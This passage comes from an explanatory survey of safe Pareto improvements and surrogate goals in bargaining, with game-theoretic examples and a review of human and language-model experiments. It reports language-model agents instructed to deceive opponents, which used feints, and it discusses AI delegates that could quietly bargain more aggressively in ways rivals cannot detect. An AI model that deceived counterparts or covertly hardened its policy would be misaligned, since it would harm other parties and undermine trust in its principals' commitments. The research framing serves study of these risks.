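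If Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that Ben will join, she expects 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 44 = 52 from demanding 60, so she prefers it to demanding 50. Ben's actual decision comes too late to change her demand, which satisfies participation independence. But her belief that he would probably join raised her demand, because if she had known he would refuse, she would have expected only 44 from demanding 60 and would have demanded 50 instead. She demands 60 whenever she thinks the chance of his joining is above 60%.

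The two conditions differ only when Ana has to guess Ben's decision. If she always learns it before she chooses, his refusal would also change what she believes, so the conditions are equivalent.

#### The case for each condition

The argument for participation independence is that, whatever Ana has decided to demand, Ben does not make her demand more by joining. In the table, she demands 60 either way, and he gets 36 by joining and 26 by refusing, so he joins. DiGiovanni says that when agents commit simultaneously, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment described earlier are enough for each agent to prefer using an SPI.

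In that setting, participation independence also holds automatically, because neither agent can react to the other's choice and renegotiation programs preserve demands by design. The condition therefore does not rule out the first example in this discussion. If Ana is certain that Ben will simulate fights, she demands 80. Ben then gets 14 by joining and −16 by refusing, so he joins willingly, even though he would have had 50 if neither of them had known about simulated fights.

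Foreknowledge independence would prevent this by requiring Ana to demand what she would have demanded from someone she expected to refuse. DiGiovanni admits that the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. It also protects against harm when the other side turns out not to use SPIs. In the 60-or-50 example, if Ben refuses after all, he and Ana have a real fight 10% of the time, whereas they would never have fought if she had ignored the prospect of an SPI.

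The condition also makes Ana worse off on average, giving her a certain 50 instead of an expected 52. Ben will join without the condition, since joining is better for him than refusing once her demand is fixed. Whether the condition is necessary therefore depends on what an SPI is meant to achieve. Participation independence may be enough to get an SPI adopted. If it is also meant to ensure that nobody ends up worse off because SPIs exist, agents need something closer to foreknowledge independence.

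The two conditions could require different things from AI developers. Suppose a company plans to give its AI system a surrogate goal in a few years. It expects conflicts to be harmless by then, so it trains the system to bargain harder now. The company's demands may not depend on which rivals later join, but they do depend on its expectation that some will. DiGiovanni quotes a similar warning from Oesterheld about someone who plans to hand his resources to an AI in 20 years and meanwhile makes many decisions differently because he knows that surrogate goals are coming.

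One remedy would be to leave such decisions to a successor that already has the surrogate goal, but DiGiovanni lists which decisions this would have to include as an open question. He also says he is not highly confident in the definitions or in the term "foreknowledge independence". What counts as a program's demand is not yet fully precise, and people could disagree about what else would have been different in both counterfactuals. The idea comes partly from Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive overall.

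### The caravan and the bandits

DiGiovanni also connects foreknowledge independence to an objection by Kovarik, who questioned whether the usual framing of SPIs is realistic. According to this objection, an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though SPIs did not exist. The agents must treat a harmless conflict as seriously as a harmful one, even though they always have an incentive not to.

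Imagine a merchant who sends a caravan along a road where bandits wait. The goods are worth 10, and each side spends 1 on food. If the bandits attack with real weapons and the caravan resists, the goods are lost and each side loses another 1 to injuries. If the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the rest.

The proposed SPI replaces the real weapons with toy ones. If the caravan would have given in to a real attack, it hands over half of the goods, and none of them get trampled. If it would have resisted, it keeps all of the goods.

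| | Real weapons | Toy weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Toy weapons are better for both sides whatever the caravan does. Against real weapons, the caravan gives in, since a payoff of 3 is better than −2. If it also gives in to toy weapons, both sides' payoffs rise from 3 to 4.

But the merchant gives the caravan its instructions before it leaves. If he expects toy weapons, he can tell it to resist and get 9 instead of 4. The bandits then get −1, less than the 3 they had before anyone suggested toy weapons. When the two sides choose simultaneously, toy weapons and resistance are the game's only equilibrium, because the bandits do better with toy weapons whatever the merchant has ordered.

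The merchant doesn't need to be sure which weapons the bandits will bring. If a share *e* of them still use real weapons, resisting gives him 9 − 11*e* on average and giving in gives him 4 − *e*, so resisting is better once more than half of the bandits have switched to toys.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose there are many merchants, each with a fixed habit, and the more successful habits spread. One simple model multiplies the share of merchants with each habit by *e*^payoff every round, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Against bandits with toy weapons, resisting earns 5 more than giving in, so the ratio of resisters to others grows by a factor of about 148 each round. If one merchant in 1,000 starts out resisting, about 13% resist after one round and 96% after two. The model and the scale of the payoffs affect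 how fast resistance spreads, but not whether it spreads.

The same could happen to companies and governments that use AI delegates. They might gradually favour systems that bargain more aggressively because those systems get better results, and might never notice that the results are better because conflict has become less harmful. A rival that inspected one of these systems would find no record of a decision to exploit the SPI.

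### What the caravan would have to promise

One reply is that the merchant should commit himself not to do this. It helps to separate two promises he could make:

1. "My caravan will respond to toy weapons exactly as it responds to real ones."
2. "I will work out what my caravan should do if all weapons were real, and it will do the same against toys."

The first promise leaves the merchant free to order the caravan to resist everyone. He would keep his word and get 9 when the bandits had toy weapons, but lose badly when they had real ones. The second promise rules this out. If all weapons were real, the caravan should give in, so it must also give in to bandits with toy weapons, and both sides get 4.

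In DiGiovanni's terms, the first promise is close to demand preservation and the second to foreknowledge independence. The bandits should accept only the second as a reason to leave their real weapons at home. On this view, an agent that hardens its policy after adopting an SPI is badly designed, and its failure doesn't count against SPIs.

A sceptic would say that the first promise is easy to understand, but nobody knows how to make the second. Once toy weapons are common, a world without them may be so different that it is unclear what the merchant would have ordered there, or whether he would have been in business at all. The bandits face the same problem in practice, because they can see that a caravan treats all weapons alike, but not whether it is tougher than it would have been if nobody had thought of toys.

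A reputation for keeping the second promise might help. If bandits can recognise a company that keeps it, they can use toy weapons against that company's caravans and real ones against everyone else's. The company then gets 4 while its competitors get 3, so honest merchants might spread instead of aggressive ones. This works only if bandits can distinguish the company from one that makes the same promise but has secretly toughened its instructions.

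Delegates can also make the second promise easier to keep. Suppose Ana and Ben send lawyers to negotiate, and a contract ties each lawyer's pay to the payoffs of the replacement game, in which a simulated fight counts as a loss of 100. Even if the lawyers know that the fight is harmless and Ana begs hers never to give in, his pay gives him a reason to ignore her. In the second version of the 50-or-80 example, he would demand 50, as her AI system did.

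However, Ana still chooses the lawyer. If she knows which lawyers are aggressive, she can hire one now that fights do less damage. She might find it hard to judge how aggressive a lawyer is, and she might just use her usual one. But people may be better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, and the same worry applies to a company choosing between several trained AI systems.

#### Promising without the other side's agreement

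The caravan could also make its promise without the bandits' agreement. If they ignore it and keep using real weapons, the caravan is no worse off than before. DiGiovanni formalizes this kind of promise by calling a target's policy *α-concession-equivalent* if the target is equally likely to give in to two equally credible threats, one against its original goal and one against a harmless substitute, when the threatener would lose *α* times as much by carrying out the first as by carrying out the second.

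For example, suppose the bandits would lose 6 from a real attack and 5 from a toy attack. A caravan with *α* = 1.2 is equally likely to give in to either. The bandits then prefer toys, because they get the same concessions and lose less when the caravan resists. DiGiovanni suggests setting *α* just above 1 if the promise is fully credible, and higher if the bandits need compensation for the risk that the caravan won't keep it.

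If toy attacks were too easy to carry out, bandits would make more of them, as with any surrogate goal. A substitute also works only for harm that the bandits threaten in order to get something else. They want the goods for their own sake, so a toy version of the goods would not work. The definition of concession-equivalence doesn't settle how often the caravan should give in. A caravan that always resists both kinds of attack meets the definition too, so the bandits still need some reason to think that the prospect of toy attacks has not made the caravan more likely to resist.

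### How the setting changes the answer

The separation clearly works once nobody can change the demands. Suppose the merchant and the bandits have sent out their delegates with binding instructions, and only then learn that they could replace real weapons with toys. Accepting the replacement cannot change the instructions, so both can judge it with the demands held fixed, and neither can lose by agreeing.

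Demands can almost be separated from the handling of conflict in an isolated dispute, as long as the parties did not choose their delegates with the SPI in mind. The same is true for an AI agent that adopts a surrogate goal and immediately hands all its later decisions to the version of itself that has that goal. The agent must not have fixed its demands already, the other side must be able to verify the change, and the goal must keep the agent as cautious about clashes as it would have been without the SPI.

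The separation fails if principals can quietly toughen their delegates after the SPI becomes available, or if competition leads to tougher delegates. If the bandits can earn 1 by farming, they quit when merchants start resisting toy weapons, because they would otherwise lose 1, and the merchants can travel in peace. But if the bandits are instead rangers who keep the road free of monsters and collect their share in the same way, both sides end up with less than the 3 they each had before the SPI. The rangers quit and get 1 from farming. Without them, the merchants would lose 1 on every trip, so they stay home and get 0.

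The party that the SPI would hurt can protect itself by moving first, but this blocks the SPI. If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives his orders, they choose real weapons, because he will then give in. They get 3 instead of −1, but both sides lose the chance of getting 4.

Repeated dealings may help. The bandits can use toy weapons as long as the merchant gives in, and return to real ones permanently if he ever resists. By resisting once, the merchant gains 5 now and loses 1 on every later trip, so he gives in if his discount factor is at least five sixths. But this punishment has the same weakness as permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because after a breach both sides would rather return to toy weapons. A party may also refuse an SPI that would benefit it now when dealings are repeated, hoping for a more favourable one later.

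The hardest cases are long-lived institutions that design their own delegates and know years in advance that SPIs will be available. Critics expect these institutions to gradually demand more, and doubt that anyone could prove they would not. Supporters think careful design could prevent this, particularly in a single AI system powerful enough to face little competition and able to commit itself before it starts to bargain. But such a system might also discover SPIs, or something better, without help from today's researchers.

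## What people and AI models do in experiments

Experiments can help test whether bargainers demand more when they have less to lose from disagreement. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) had pairs of people bargain over money. If a pair disagreed, an arbitrator would divide the money in some versions of the experiment, and both people would get nothing in another. Pairs failed to agree much more often in the versions with an arbitrator.

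The result fits the worry that people take less care to avoid a clash when its consequences are milder. But it concerns how often people disagreed, not how much they demanded. An arbitrator also does more than reduce the harm from conflict, since someone may refuse a fair offer in the hope that the arbitrator will award them more.

### Imitating stubborn opponents

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) recreated Abreu and Gul's war of attrition in a laboratory and added computer players that made a fixed demand and never gave way.

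Participants often copied the computer players' demand, as the theory predicts. Others began by asking only for the share that such a demand would leave them. But participants made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer than it predicts.

One possible reason is that researchers cannot remove stubborn people from an experiment, so participants may have expected some human opponents to be stubborn, in addition to the stubborn players the researchers had added. If so, the game they played differed from the one the researchers had set up. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is most useful where the source of stubbornness is well established.

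### Contracts that renegotiation should have made useless

In the earlier hold-up example, Ana would not spend 40 to improve a machine, even with a contract that let Ben buy it for 99, because he could refuse delivery and bargain the price down to 50. *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) tested such contracts, called option contracts, in an experiment with 960 participants. As in the example, the investment directly benefited the other party.

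Renegotiation should have made these contracts useless too, yet they significantly increased investment compared with having no contract.

The original price can give Ana a reason to invest even if renegotiation changes it. She gets 20 if she doesn't improve the machine, so she gains from improving it as long as the renegotiated price is above 60. If agreeing on 99 at the start raises the final price from 50 to 65, she has enough reason to invest.

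Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that an idea from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008) may explain their result. On this theory, a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party that gets less than that may retaliate in small ways that no court can punish, such as doing the work less carefully.

Bartling and Schmidt (2015) tested this idea more directly in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*. They compared two groups of buyers and sellers in the same strategic situation, one renegotiating a contract and the other bargaining with no earlier contract. Both groups had the same amount to gain from a deal and the same payoffs if they made no deal, so any difference between them had to come from the earlier contract.

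Sellers who were renegotiating asked for markups about 45% lower than sellers without a contract did. Buyers were also more likely to reject a markup of a given size if it changed an existing agreement. The effect was no stronger when sellers had competed for the original contract.

These results conflict with two assumptions in Maskin and Moore's model. The model assumes that the renegotiated outcome depends only on the state of the world and the outcome the contract prescribes, but Bartling and Schmidt held both fixed and the renegotiated outcomes still differed. It also assumes that renegotiation always captures every available gain, but each rejected markup left a gain unrealized.

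In earlier experiments, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that when a contract left the price open and the buyer chose a low one, sellers sometimes cut quality, at a small cost to themselves. Sellers did this less often when the contract had fixed the price. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), the researchers added two features of real trade: informal agreements that no court would enforce and the option to revise the contract later.

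Fehr and colleagues found that contracts still shaped what people felt entitled to. But the chance to make an informal agreement or revise the contract changed how people judged the outcome, even when they didn't use it. This casts doubt, at least for people, on DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumption that adding a fallback leaves the other side's behaviour unchanged unless both programs use it. However, Fehr and colleagues measured reactions to outcomes, not opening demands.

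### Language models that read and write strategies

Programs that renegotiate must predict what other programs would do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether large language models can do a simple version of this. They took 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked each model whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

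Some programs have revealing names, so the test had two harder versions. One removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names, and the other scrambled every name in the code.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
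| **Kimi K2, reasoning step by step** | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The twelve models tested also included DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 and three Qwen 2.5 models. Scrambling the names made only a small difference overall, which suggests the models were following the logic of the code. They were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

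Even the best model made about one error in six on scrambled code. If two such agents each had to read the other's program, and their errors were independent, both would be right only about 71% of the time. A renegotiation program also has a harder task, because it has to predict what its counterpart would do against a particular default, not just against constant cooperation. All twelve models are now old, and newer ones may well be more accurate, but these scores don't show by how much.

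Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had Kimi K2 write programs as well as read them. Two Kimi K2 agents each submitted a Python program that could read the other's code, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could see its opponent's last one and how the games had gone. Each run had ten such stages, with ten runs for each pairing.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 if the opponent takes one of that colour. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

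Agents told to avoid deception wrote programs that relied heavily on defences against exploitation, and they used direct imitation the most. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. A likely reason is that it is harder to trick an opponent that can read the code.

This experiment shows that language models can make conditional commitments of the kind used in program games. But each commitment lasted only ten rounds, after which the agent could replace it without penalty. Neither game required the agents to choose between rival efficient outcomes, as Ana and Ben must when they pick a slot, so the experiment doesn't show how often such agents would commit to incompatible demands.

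*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This could avoid the brittleness of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But DiGiovanni and colleagues' results assume exact reading, and nobody appears to have tested how a renegotiation program performs when its reader makes mistakes.

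### Contracts and mediators between language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of helping language models cooperate. They tested six models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 family, in four games where individual incentives lead to a result that is worse for everyone. The games were a public goods game, a game about trusting someone with an investment, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

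When the models played each game once with no help, all of them consistently failed to cooperate, whether or not they used extended reasoning. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** Players meet new partners and can see their past behaviour.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
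- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments between themselves that depend on what each one does.

A contract can remove the temptation to defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this study has the same payoffs as Ana and Ben's weekly game. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. Cooperating is then better for Ana whatever Ben does. If he cooperates, she gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

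A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then gives Ana 2 if Ben delegates too, and never gives her less than defecting would. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example worked the same way.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among rational players. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best with the more capable models. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners kept changing.

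The researchers also simulated a population in which strategies that earned more became more common. Cooperation increased under the mechanisms, because a mechanism such as an enforced contract can make cooperation the more profitable choice. In the caravan example, the same kind of process spread resistance to toy weapons, because resisting them was more profitable.

The models' written reasoning usually referred, at least in part, to self-interest and equilibrium play. This suggests that they cooperated because the rules made it worthwhile, not because they had become more generous. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and colleagues in which earlier language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. How readily one generation of models forgives a breach may therefore be a poor guide to how readily the next will.

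The study is the closest test so far of binding agreements between language models, but it does not test renegotiation. The models choose whether to enter a contract, and the rules of the game then enforce the payments. An agent cannot breach the contract and propose new terms, and two agents cannot jointly cancel a penalty, even if both want to.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) comes closer to real trade by placing agents in a marketplace with several goods. It adds sanctions, a judicial process and other institutions, and includes attackers whose prompts have been optimised to cause harm. These additions test whether rules still hold when some agents are hostile, but not what two willing parties would do with a rule that had become inconvenient to both.

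### Making a language model take harmless threats seriously

A surrogate goal works only if the agent treats a threat against that goal as seriously as a threat against its principal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into language models. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money.

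The experiment used 101 scenarios in which one threat could be swapped for another. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an advertisement. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the model hadn't started giving in to every threat.

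The researchers compared four methods:

1. **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
2. **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model on examples so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
3. **Three separate steps:** The model first checked for a surrogate threat. In a new conversation, it rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat. In a third conversation, it responded to the rewritten version.
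4. **Three steps with a trained translator:** This was the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. The merchant likewise had less reason to give in when he expected toy weapons. In the third method, the model that makes the decision sees only what looks like an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it normally would.

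To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in. If it gave in to an ordinary threat 6 times and to the surrogate version 10 times, the rates were 0.3 and 0.5, and the squared difference was 0.04. They averaged these squared differences over all scenarios and corrected for the noise from using only 20 samples.

Comparing only overall rates could have missed changes in how a model responds to individual threats. For example, if a model normally gives in to one threat 10% of the time and to another 90% of the time, and a surrogate goal reverses these rates, the average stays at 50%.

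Fine-tuning and the three-step method were about equally good at matching the model's normal responses, and both were much better than prompting. The researchers tested for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, and with standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong side effects in some tests. The three-step method had the fewest, because it doesn't change the model's behavior when it detects no surrogate threat.

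In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the task trivial because a model that refuses everything treats both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote instructions that produced more varied responses and discouraged giving in to pointless threats. The results show how well a surrogate goal preserves this instructed behaviour, but a deployed agent may bargain differently.

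Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024 and used a GPT-4 model from late 2023 to write the scenarios and some of the training responses. No one appears to have published the same measurements for current models. A newer model might follow a simple prompt more faithfully, or it might more readily infer that burning money does not harm its principal.

The study also tested only the target of a threat. The threats were fixed text, so no opponent could ask for more or choose which goal to threaten. Since the agent was supposed to care equally about both goals, an opponent would have had no particular reason to choose the harmless threat.

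In the caravan example, the first promise is to respond to toy weapons the same way as to real ones, and the experiment shows that a language model can come close to keeping it. The second promise and its related independence conditions concern an earlier choice, which is the bargaining policy a company gives its agent. The experiment does not show that a company would choose the same policy if it knew that most threats would be harmless.

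### Whether models can reason about SPIs

A future AI system might adopt an SPI without being designed to, but only if it understood the idea. DiGiovanni reports in his 2026 agenda that, anecdotally, current models are "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even with a lot of context, though they do help with some conceptual tasks. This is an informed impression, since he gives no scores, model names or number of trials.

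The agenda also describes tests that the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to run. In tests of behaviour, a model fails if it recommends a commitment that could needlessly rule out an SPI, even when a user has asked for that commitment, or if it overlooks an SPI that is clearly advisable. Other tests concern how models think, such as whether they can recognise an SPI from a definition, know which questions experts still dispute, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment.

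The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to others. Later tests may use more elaborate environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, based on the board game Diplomacy. They also want to see whether models do better when given reading material about SPIs, although the anecdotal remark gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough.

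The agenda links to a preliminary example of a failure, which can show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) follows up with a suggested workflow and next steps based on what DiGiovanni has tried so far. The work is in a private repository, and the guide's summary includes no results.

DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. The Center is separately developing a benchmark of how well models can do research on SPIs, for example by finding mistakes in a theoretical claim. It plans to keep the benchmark internal for now so that AI companies don't train on it. A model that scores well can analyse an SPI but might still choose not to use one.

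### The missing test of demands

No published experiment appears to test whether language models demand more when they know that conflict will be less damaging. The nearest evidence is on aggressive bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models earned similar amounts with different strategies.

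Bargainers can therefore gain overall from high demands even when those demands often fail. But a rejected trade does much less harm than a carried-out threat, and the study compared types of bargainer without varying how harmful conflict was.

A direct test could use the earlier choice between demanding 50, which Ben always accepts, and demanding 80, which risks a fight. Researchers could randomly assign agents to three groups:

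| Group | What the agents know when they choose demands | What happens after a clash |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Fights are real | A real fight |
| **2** | Fights will be simulated | A simulated fight |
| **3** | Fights are real, as far as they know | An unexpected offer to simulate the fight |

If agents in group 2 demanded 80 more often than those in group 1, the prospect of less damaging conflict would have raised their demands. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show how much agents gain from simulated fights when their demands cannot change. Agents in a fourth group could expect a simulated fight and then meet an opponent who refuses it, which would show whether a mistaken expectation leads to more real fights.

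The same test should include the people or systems that write the agents' instructions. An agent told to demand 80 might do so in every group, even if its principal gave that instruction only because fights had become harmless. Studies of language models usually test the agent alone, which would miss this effect on the principal's choice.

Researchers also do not seem to have directly tested whether language models would add a fallback to a program, accept enough outcomes to reach the guaranteed minimum, or rush to commit before learning about each other. The Scheduling Game would be a simple setting for the first tests.
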